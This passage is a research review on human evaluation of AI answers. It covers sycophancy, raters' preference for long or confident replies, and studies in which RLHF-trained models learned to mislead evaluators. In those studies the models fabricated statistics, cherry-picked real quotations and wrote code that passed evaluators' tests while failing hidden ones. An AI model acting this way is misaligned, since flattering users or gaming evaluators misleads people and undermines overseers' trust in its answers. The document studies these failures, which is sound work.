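Raters have only a weak overall preference for agreement, and some of it is justified because the user is right. In HH-RLHF, raters favoured agreement much more when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong on a moral or personal matter. Chatbot Arena's voters did the opposite, perhaps because they were choosing what they personally liked. These results count against the claim that people generally reward flattery. Rewarding justified agreement is still risky, because a reward model trained on many valid claims may learn to reward agreement in general.

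### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

Sharma and colleagues also tested cases where the agreeable answer was wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions and, for each, prepared three kinds of reply to a user who believed it: a bare correction such as "That seems wrong to me," a correction with an explanation, and a reply that agreed. To make the agreeing replies persuasive, the researchers told a model to deceive subtly, drew 4,096 replies and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

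Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored an explained correction above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Misconceptions counted as harder if Claude 2 rated them more likely to be true. The hardest group includes the beliefs that the sun is yellow when viewed from space and that veins look blue because of deoxygenated blood.

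Five crowdworkers also judged each pair of replies, one that corrected the misconception with an explanation and one that agreed with it, without looking anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The paper charts this trend without stating percentages. These crowdworkers were not the users who held the beliefs, so they had little reason to feel flattered, and they probably erred mostly by misjudging which reply was true. Flattery can matter more when users rate answers addressed to them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again.

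This was a severe test because the false replies came from a model trying to deceive and the raters couldn't check facts. Sharma and colleagues also warn that a few of the misconceptions may be true. But the test shows what raters would face if training made a model very good at defending errors.

A reward model can also fail to choose a true answer when one is available. The researchers had the Claude 2 reward model choose among 4,096 replies from the model that was trying to deceive. For the hardest misconceptions, its choice failed to correct the user about 75% of the time, while a perfect judge, which always picks a truthful reply if there is one, would have failed about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model chose a different reply even though the 4,096 included a correction.

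The deceptive model was still more truthful with selection than without it. When the researchers used the same reward model to choose among up to 32 ordinary answers, the selected answers were less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to bias its feedback towards the user's tastes and to repeat users' mistakes. Some sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so ratings can't be its only cause.

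### Confident answers

Raters may also mistake confidence for accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers' overall quality, and another marked errors. The researchers checked some of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

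Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more. The cautious answers may have had fewer errors only because they tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The quality scores also correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53), where 1 is a perfect correlation. Good answers may sound more assertive, so this doesn't establish that tone caused the higher scores. The higher scores for more complex answers seem partly deserved, since the researchers found fewer factual errors in them.

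In an earlier part of the study, some crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error while others scored overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer that the same model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement about the world false. Their overall impression of an answer probably affected how they marked specific errors. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Plausibility as Failure*, where evaluators who scored chatbots on separate criteria often confused correctness with relevance or consistency.

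If style affects approval this much, a model could win approval by learning style alone. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) studied models trained to imitate a stronger commercial system. Raters liked the imitations, but the training had not increased the models' knowledge. Hosking and colleagues offer tentative evidence that training on ratings also changes tone. Llama 2, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. This evidence comes from a single model, which differed from the others in more than its use of ratings.

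### Longer answers

Length has a similar effect. Singhal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that reward models' scores correlated very strongly with length, and that much of the reward a policy gained in training came from writing longer answers. The remedies they tried included changing the preference data, the reward model and the KL penalty. These generally brought length back towards the starting model's, sometimes without making the answers worse, but none worked in every setting.

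That finding concerns reward models, which can exaggerate people's preference for longer answers, as Stiennon and colleagues' did. The PRISM dataset provides evidence about people themselves. Its participants, from 75 countries, rated answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared answers to the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote them and where they appeared on the screen.

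Of the twelve features measured, length had the strongest link with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Relevance to the prompt was linked to scores 3.7 points higher, lists and headings to scores 1.9 points higher, and the language of refusals and disclaimers to scores 2.1 points lower. People also perceived longer answers as more factual. But the density of names and numbers, a rough measure of how much hard information an answer contains, had almost no link with how factual it seemed.

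Longer answers may have contained more useful information, and Chen and colleagues had no gold labels to check this against. The data also come from late-2023 models with a length limit, so half of the answers were 57 words or fewer. Someone who prefers 80 words to 40 won't necessarily prefer 2,000 to 1,000.

Chatbot Arena corrects its rankings for style by including features such as length and formatting in the Bradley–Terry formula. In a version with length alone, it becomes

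P(voter prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γ × d))

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' corrected scores, d is the difference in length between their answers, and γ is how much voters seem to value length. Suppose a wordy model wins 60% of its votes against a terse one, and that if the two were otherwise equal, the wordy model would win 62% because of its longer answers. The corrected scores then predict that the wordy model would win only 48% of votes at equal length, so the terse model ranks higher.

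Correcting for length stops a model from climbing the rankings just by padding its answers. But it also removes credit for extra length that was useful, and it doesn't help voters identify which answers are true. A model that writes convincing falsehoods at the average length keeps its whole advantage.

### A falsehood or no answer

In most of these studies, raters had to work out for themselves which answer was true, but Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, told participants that one answer was false. They paid Americans on a crowdwork site to compare pairs of ChatGPT answers about recent events that the model couldn't know about. One answer admitted that ChatGPT might not know, and the other gave false information. In one experiment, participants chose the false answer 247 times out of 355 (70%). In another, participants also had to say afterwards whether a sentence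 in their chosen answer was true, and had to wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. They still chose the false answer 273 times out of 400 (68%). The second figure is more reliable, because the paper's breakdown of the first experiment by gender has the two counts swapped.

Most of these participants weren't fooled, since 85% of those who chose the falsehood in the second experiment judged the sentence correctly. In Lombrozo's experiments, by contrast, most students gave up the simple explanation once they had read that it was less likely. But her students could switch to another explanation, while these participants could only switch to an uninformative answer.

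So the experiment doesn't show that people prefer falsehoods to useful truths. Nobody had to act on the answers either, and someone asked which response they prefer may reasonably judge the writing. Participants rated accuracy as more important than confidence, and some said they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted ignorance. The 400 choices also came from only 80 people, who made five each, so the choices weren't all independent.

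A related pair of experiments suggests that people choose differently when the truth is useful to them. Participants chose between two versions of the same ChatGPT answer, one plain and the other with true statements in bold and false ones crossed out. They picked the plain version 60% of the time, often because it looked neater. This fell to 51% when they had to judge a sentence afterwards. But the follow-up question hardly affected the choice between a false statement and an admission of ignorance.

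Whatever the reasons for these choices, a reward model trained on them would score the falsehood higher. Strong optimisation could then make the policy give the false answer almost every time, even though only 68% of the choices favoured it.

### Short answers or long ones

Raters have favoured short or tidy answers in some settings and long ones in others. These findings don't support a general rule that people reward simple answers, which was the original worry.

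Short and tidy answers do well when the task calls for brevity, or when checking a longer answer would take work. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers liked summaries that left out unnecessary words, and the 2019 contractors liked copied sentences. Explanations with a single cause also appeal to people who want one explanation for everything and haven't seen the probabilities. Long answers do well when the question is open, the alternatives are brief and the reader can't easily check the content. Most of the PRISM conversations were probably like this. Chen and colleagues detected requests for more detail from 24% of PRISM participants and for less from 7%, although their method missed many indirect requests.

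The favoured answers seem to have some merit that a reader can see without checking whether they are right. A copied sentence is easy to find in the source, a long answer with headings looks thorough, and an assertive one sounds knowledgeable. Answers that leave the question open or give the reader more to do tend to lose, including refusals, bare corrections and admissions of ignorance. Oliveira and colleagues report that their evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, and accepted well-written errors as credible.

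If this is right, raters might well prefer a longer wrong answer about the two loans to both the tidy wrong answer and the correct one, which has to explain that the result depends on the contract. The longer answer could set out the monthly payments in a table and pick one loan without mentioning early repayment. A proper test would vary length, tone and correctness separately and compare people's choices with an answer key.

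### What people say they value

Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. On average, they gave 90 to helpfulness and 89 to being factual and informative. The survey had no question about length.

Chen and colleagues tested whether people who cared more about a quality also rewarded it more. They found no clear link on average when they measured the qualities with simple features of the text, such as the density of names and numbers for factual content. But people who put more weight on a quality did give higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong in it. This suggests that their stated values were sincere and influenced their ratings through their impressions. Longer answers seemed more factual, so someone who wants facts may end up rewarding length.

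People's stated preferences matched their ratings better when those preferences were about something concrete. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. A developer would probably learn more by asking people how long an answer should be than by asking how much they value conciseness or accuracy in general.

### Whether the same rater would choose again

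Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that every rating reflects a preference. One PRISM participant said "Hello" to a model on three occasions, got the same short greeting back each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in which the same person had rated both. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these pairs.

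They then examined 44 of these inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They classified 57% as "non-attitudes", scores from people with no real opinion, as with the greeting. Another 32% seemed to be opinions formed on the spot. One person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive.

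These percentages describe only the inconsistent cases, and four fifths of the 683 pairs had similar scores. PRISM's participants also rated up to four answers side by side, so the same greeting might get 100 beside poor answers and 10 beside good ones. Scores can change a lot even when a person still prefers the same answer, so the figures may exaggerate how unstable people's choices are.

Random inconsistency among raters mostly averages out, but Ghafouri and colleagues also found inconsistency that skewed scores in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between inconsistency and lower scores could partly be an effect of the scale, because someone who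 rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether excluding such raters would produce a better reward model.

Working conditions could also shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under prolonged stress, for example after reviewing disturbing content, may prefer different answers, such as more emotionally intense ones. If many raters work under the same conditions, averaging their choices would not remove the shift. So far this is a hypothesis with five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study. Public preference data rarely record how long a rater had been working or what they had just read, so testing some of the predictions would require developers' own records.

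## From 2023: whether people notice that an AI's answer is wrong

Inconsistent ratings and a liking for long answers would do less harm if people reliably rejected wrong answers. Since 2023, several research groups have tested whether they do, mostly by showing people AI answers that the researchers had already checked for correctness. None of the groups trained a model on the resulting judgements, so their studies measure only how well people detect errors, using the false positive rate or something close to it.

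### Programmers who could run the code

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They checked ChatGPT's responses sentence by sentence and found errors in 52% of the answers. They also asked 12 programmers to judge some of these answers alongside human answers to the same questions. When an answer was wrong, the programmers failed to notice 39% of the time.

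All 12 programmers ran code from at least one answer, seven looked up unfamiliar terms, and everyone had a second answer for comparison. But running code exposes only some kinds of error, and the programmers often missed mistakes they could have confirmed only by setting up a full programming environment or reading long documentation. Seven of the 12 said ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations had persuaded them.

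On average, participants could still tell which source was better. They rated the human answers 4.4 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.2, and preferred the human answer 65% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% contained errors. The meaning of that figure depends on how many of the ChatGPT answers they saw were wrong. If about three quarters were, it shows only that errors made little difference to which ChatGPT answers people liked.

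Current models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 did, which can greatly reduce how many wrong answers people accept. Suppose readers accept 39% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. If 52% of a model's answers are wrong, about 32% of the answers they accept are wrong. If 5% are wrong, that share drops to about 2%. Greater accuracy therefore protects readers even if they get no better at checking, unless the remaining errors are the most convincing ones.

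### A wrong answer instead of none

A model can also fail without fooling anyone, by declining to answer or producing text that isn't an answer. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, call such replies avoidant. They tested 32 models from three families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting a list. The larger models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers than the early models, but also more wrong ones, because they rarely avoided the question.

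Zhou and colleagues asked people, mostly non-experts, to label models' replies as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. The researchers looked for a safe range of difficulty, in which people would seldom mistake a wrong answer for a right one. They found one only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. People could tell which questions were hard, and models made more errors on them, but people weren't more likely to reject the answers.

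People can easily notice a wrong answer to an anagram. A solution is much easier to check than to find, since anyone can cross off the letters. Another test question asked for the largest city within 98 kilometres of Altea, a town in Spain. A reader needs a map and population figures to check the answer, and any well-known city in the region will sound reasonable.

When models give fewer avoidant replies, people can accept more wrong answers even if their judgement stays the same. For example, an early model might give a right answer 30% of the time, a wrong one 20% of the time and no real answer the other 50%, while a later model is right 60% of the time and wrong 40% of the time. If people accept half the wrong answers from each, they are misled by 10% of the early model's replies and 20% of the later model's, even though the later model is right twice as often.

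Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers caused some of this by penalising hedged answers. But their comparison can't isolate the effect of human ratings, because some of the instruction-following models were never trained on ratings.

### Longer explanations

In the programming study, participants blamed their mistakes partly on how thorough the explanations looked. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants saw language models' answers with explanations of three lengths, written to express low, medium or high certainty. Participants were more confident in an answer when its explanation sounded more certain, regardless of the model or type of question. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

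Making readers more confident in right and wrong answers alike can weaken the reward for accuracy. Suppose readers judge how right each answer looks and accept any answer above some threshold. Their judgements follow two bell curves of the same width, with the curve for right answers centred higher. If readers accept 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.3 points of approval. Now suppose longer explanations make every answer look more right by the same amount, while the threshold stays the same. If readers now accept 90% of right answers, they will also accept 67% of wrong ones, and each point of accuracy will add only 0.23 points of approval. Readers can still tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before, but training on their approval rewards accuracy about a quarter less.

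### Physics students and wrong feedback

People may notice an error more easily if it concerns their own work. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (Maus, Kieser and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutoring system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for secondary school students entering the German Physics Olympiad. The students submitted a solution, received up to 100 words of feedback, revised their solution and received feedback again. The researchers gave the model the relevant concepts, formulas and solution steps for each problem to keep it accurate, but they still found errors in 13 of the 64 cases in which students had rated the feedback.

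The students rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the feedback seemed factually correct. To avoid counting anyone twice, Maus and colleagues compared ratings only for the most popular problem. The average was 4.3 for the 27 students whose feedback was right and 4.0 for the nine whose feedback was wrong. The difference isn't statistically significant, but with so few students, a true gap of a whole point would also fit the data, so the comparison is weak evidence that students can't tell right feedback from wrong.

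Only two students mentioned an error in the feedback in their written comments, although commenting was optional and others may have noticed errors without saying so. One of the two had solved the problem correctly with an unusual choice of axes, and the model had marked the solution wrong. The student rated the feedback 1 out of 5 and explained why the solution was right. This student could compare the feedback with a correct answer they had already worked out, which someone who needs the tutor's help usually can't do.

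### Corrections that readers overlook

People can also miss the correct part of an answer. Suppose a borrower tells a chatbot that a 6% loan is cheaper than another because its rate is lower, and asks for something to read on the subject. A good reply would point out the mistake and provide the reading, but the borrower may look only at the reading.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes a test of this with 300 crowdworkers who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each read five replies to a student who had made a false claim about an academic subject and asked for search terms or resources. Depending on the group, the replies said outright that the claim was wrong, hinted that it was wrong, praised or confirmed the claim before hinting, or only affirmed it. Participants rated the claim's accuracy before and after reading, and listed three search terms they would use.

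Among English and German speakers, only the outright corrections reliably lowered belief in the false statements. Even after a correction, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, and German speakers 43.8%. When the reply only hinted at the mistake, both groups did so about 29% of the time. Among Chinese speakers, only the affirmation followed by a hint had a significant effect. This difference could be chance, since each group had only about 25 people if the groups were equal in size. The Chinese speakers were also more highly educated.

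The replies were long and technical. Replies to requests of this kind averaged about 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines questioned the statement. The task may also have made the corrections easier to miss, because the researchers hid their purpose and had participants look for search terms. Someone who had asked whether the statement was true would presumably have read more carefully, but people often mention a false belief while asking about something else. The seven models questioned the false statement in 65% of their replies to such requests, usually only indirectly.

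Raters who overlook a correction can't reward it. If two replies offer the same reading but only one corrects the borrower, a rater who skims may choose between them based on tone. The correction may then count against the more truthful reply.

### Whether true arguments persuade more

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether falsehoods are harder to defend in conversation, so that a person who questions an answer will usually find its weak point. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The students got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

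Each student then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, using false claims if necessary. The instructions warned students that the advisor might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, the advisor always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. In the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer. In this experiment, students saw the correct answer after each conversation. A second experiment with 128 students left out that feedback, and a third with 420 students compared the versions with and without it.

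The table shows how often students adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Student's view of the fifth question | Feedback | Advisor right four times before | Advisor wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The difference in the last row is not statistically significant. In that row, the students started with the right answer and were about 95% confident in it, and the advisor always argued for the wrong one. After four wrong answers, the advisor still persuaded almost half of them to give up the right answer.

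An encouraging result from the same experiment is that advisors arguing for true answers persuaded 81% of the students who disagreed with them in the first four conversations without feedback, while advisors arguing for false answers persuaded only 48%. However, Jones and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and the advisors arguing for true answers had been right all along, so students may have been responding to the advisor's record instead of the argument. In the very first conversation, when no advisor had a record, the figures were 65% and 59%, which is not a significant difference.

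For a fairer test, the researchers pooled those conversations from all four experiments in which the advisor's record couldn't affect the comparison. In these 677 disagreements, the models persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. The advantage grew with people's initial confidence in their own answer, from about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 points at 90%. Most of this came from people who were confident and right, and so harder to mislead.

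If approval followed persuasion in these proportions, training would barely reward accuracy on questions where people were only 50% confident, and people mostly ask chatbots about things they aren't sure of. Confidence was also a poor guide to correctness, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

In the version of the third experiment where students saw only a statement of the answer, truth had no advantage. Of the students who disagreed with a true hint, 25% accepted it, compared with 32% for a false one. This suggests that the advantage comes from the discussion, where a false position can be harder to defend. The model conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it defended the truth. The advantage may instead arise because models argue better for answers they would have given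 anyway. If so, it would disappear on questions where the model is mistaken.

In the last experiment, which recruited adults online, human advisors persuaded others 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% of the time when arguing for a falsehood. For GPT-5 the figures were 78% and 63%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. When people had to defend a false answer that they had rejected themselves, they succeeded only 26% of the time. People who have learned from everyday conversation that false claims tend to come with weak arguments may therefore be poorly prepared to judge a language model's arguments.

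These models' responses were meant to persuade, and nobody paid the participants for accuracy, so the results probably exaggerate how often an ordinary chatbot's mistakes would convince someone who had money at stake. Opening with flattery was also associated with successful persuasion, but the researchers didn't vary it experimentally.

### Time, expertise, evidence and feedback

These studies offer little evidence that people miss errors for lack of time. The students in the first advisor experiment could talk for five minutes but stopped after 1.2 on average. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports an experiment in which people judged claims with retrieved evidence, a model's explanation, both or neither. The time they took had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.099, where 1 would be perfect). Among people who saw only the model's explanation, slower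 judgements tended to be less accurate (−0.54). People also slow down when they are struggling, so thinking longer may not have made them less accurate. Extra time probably helps only people who have a way to check the answer, like the programmers who could run the code.

Expertise has a less consistent effect. *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions* reports that people with low confidence that they could solve a mathematics problem sometimes rated a model's wrong solution as completely correct. This fits the view that people need to know a subject to catch mistakes in it, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between programmers' knowledge of a topic and the errors they missed. Their study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have failed to detect a link. In Jones and colleagues' much larger sample, students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable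 about physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly, but the advisor persuaded them just as often. Students who said they enjoyed thinking hard about problems were somewhat more resistant.

Few of those students called themselves advanced, so we can infer little from this about real specialists. In the earlier neuroscience experiments, only the experts were unimpressed by irrelevant brain science. None of the studies here tested leading researchers on problems at the edge of their own field, where even an expert may be unable to check an answer quickly.

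Evidence helps most when it settles the question, as the letters of an anagram do. Evidence that is relevant but not decisive can make people more confident without making them right. In the claim-checking experiment, people without help had little confidence in their judgements, while those with help averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they were wrong. People who had seen retrieved evidence were more confident than those who had seen only a model's explanation, whether they were right or wrong. Nakano and colleagues had worried that citations would have this effect on WebGPT's readers. Still, the paper's full title says that language models help people check claims, "except when they are convincingly wrong".

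Feedback had the clearest effect. When students in the third advisor experiment received bare hints that were always wrong, and saw the correct answer each time, the share who followed a hint they disagreed with fell from 29% to 4% over four questions. Without feedback, the share did not fall like this. People even seemed to notice some of the false arguments without concluding that the advisor was unreliable.

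But the students learned how far to trust this particular advisor. That solves the problem if the advisor is always wrong and there are only two answers to choose from. A rater judging a model that is usually right needs to spot its wrong answers, and the feedback did little to help with that. In the first experiment, after four rounds of feedback, advisors in the fifth conversation succeeded 82% of the time when arguing for false answers and 76% when arguing for true ones, a difference that was not significant. The students' accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% afterwards. Feedback also requires a gold label for each practice question, and a developer who has gold labels can use them to reward correct answers directly. Training raters this way is therefore worthwhile only if it helps them judge questions whose answers nobody has checked.

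## From 2024: whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing

A model trained on the judgements of people who miss errors might learn to make fewer errors, or to make errors that people are less likely to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's answers before and after training. They called the second outcome U-Sophistry, short for "unintended sophistry". In earlier experiments, researchers had usually asked models for misleading answers, as Sharma and colleagues did when they told a model to deceive subtly.

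### Two tasks with known answers

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (the word pieces that language models read). For each question, Wen and colleagues gave the model the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Three to five people with no time limit decided which answer counted as correct. The second task used APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

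The researchers tried two reward models for the reading questions: one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they imitated how people check code. Because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for their problem.

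This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person and another. The full set of tests, which defined correctness, had a correlation of only 0.49, so two easy tests predicted approval better than correctness did.

Both language models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Each first learned to imitate sample answers and then went through reinforcement learning.

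Wen and colleagues hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers. They could see the passage but had only three minutes per question, and a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and none of the judges knew whether an answer came from before or after the reinforcement learning.

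### More approval without more accuracy

Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely changed.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

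The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions it failed don't affect them. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

These figures also make it possible to estimate where the extra approval went. Let a be the share of answers that are right, and W the share that are wrong but accepted. An evaluator's error is either a wrong answer accepted or a right one rejected, so

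approval + error rate = a + 2W

If the share of correct answers stayed exactly the same, the share of answers that were wrong but accepted rose by half the combined increase in approval and judging errors. On that assumption, it rose by about 11 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 8 with the general reward and 14 in programming. Nearly all of the extra approval therefore went to wrong answers with the general reward and in programming. With the task-specific reward, accepted wrong answers increased by more than approval did, so people must have accepted fewer right answers.

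This is worse than over-optimisation that only exploits a reward model's errors, because here the people who read the results approved of them.

Wen and colleagues found that neither reduced effort nor a few gullible evaluators explained the result. After the models were trained, the readers still used their full three minutes, and the programmers spent slightly longer (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two reading set-ups and for nine of the ten programmers. With only ten programmers, though, the programming result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

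The researchers also trained models on the gold labels and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness went up this time, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. So reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make wrong answers much more convincing. But for the reading task, this comparison changed two things at once, because the reward now depended on the right answer and no longer depended on the argument. The arguments stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

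### How the wrong answers persuaded

The model invented evidence before and after training, but training made it better at doing so. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsense or irrelevant to the answer. After training, the model defended a wrong answer about the effects of redirecting money towards open-access journals with a quotation full of figures on economic benefits, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated statistics. The evaluator agreed with the answer because of the "statement and statistics".

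The trained model also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. This is harder to catch because an evaluator who looks up the quotation will find it. Its arguments became more consistent too. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which gave evaluators an easy reason to reject the answer.

Incorrect programs from the trained model often passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, while incorrect programs from the earlier model typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the hidden tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the hidden tests, but its mistake was easier to spot.

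The wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that break up a task, and more tangled conditions and loops. An evaluator who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on tests, which the model had learned to pass during training. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious slips that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Avoiding those slips is an improvement, but it left evaluators with fewer clues that a program was wrong.

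Wen and colleagues tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On U-Sophistry, Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing. The trained model may not have represented its wrong programs as wrong, which would have left the probe nothing to detect. If so, the case differs from that of the guarded diamond, where the system has information about the theft that the owner lacks.

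### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on this work but ended up challenging it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reran the training on the reading task with the general reward model and, as in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, which would not be expected if the answers depended on the story. The published starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

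The model saw only the first 480 or so tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length, because the training code cut off the rest. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the truncated text was enough to settle the question, and in about 86 to 88% of cases it judged that it wasn't. The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story.

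A model that hasn't seen the relevant part of the story can't do much to become more accurate. It can only gain approval by making its arguments sound better, whichever answer it has guessed. A judge without the story can't check quotations, so the model isn't penalized for inventing them. Under these conditions, more convincing wrong answers are roughly what anyone would predict, and the result is weak evidence about a model that could have found the right answer.

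Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the reward model the full story. This required a newer language model, Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 can't handle texts that long. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%. The reward also rose, but there was no longer any sign of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the intended task.

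This is good evidence that approval can teach a model to be right when it can find the right answer and the judge can check it. But the model started at 49% accuracy, no better than chance, so it had a lot of easy room to improve. A model that already answers most questions correctly has less to gain from accuracy and may have more to gain from persuasion.

### Which change removed the reward hacking

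Chandna and colleagues made several changes at once, so they ran a further test to separate the effects. They kept the new model and the new prompts but went back to cutting the story shown to the model and withholding the story from the reward model.

| Story | Model and prompts | Accuracy after training | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut for the model, withheld from the judge | Original | About 50% | Yes |
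| Cut for the model, withheld from the judge | New | Close to chance | No |
| Full | New | 72% | No |

Restoring the full story clearly accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. But the reward hacking had already disappeared before the story was restored, so the new model or the new prompts must have removed it. Chandna and colleagues didn't test those two changes separately. Their summary says the hacking was "entirely due to" the missing text, which this test contradicts. They also argue, fairly, that the original result is fragile whichever change was responsible.

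The test's definition of reward hacking is also too narrow, because it includes only cases where reward rises and accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that people accepted more wrong answers while accuracy stayed roughly level. A model whose accuracy stays near chance while it learns to argue better would not count as reward hacking under this definition, even if it fooled people more often.

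Nobody knows how convincing the wrong answers were in the run that reached 72%, because only human evaluators could settle that and Chandna and colleagues didn't recruit any. They acknowledge this, and that they corrected only one of the three set-ups. Each run with the full story took about three days on eight expensive graphics processors, and they had an academic budget.

Wrong answers could have become much more convincing without people accepting more of them overall. Suppose people accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before this run and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original experiment. Accepted wrong answers would then fall from about 24% of all answers to about 20%, because far fewer answers were wrong after the run. People would still find the remaining errors harder to catch.

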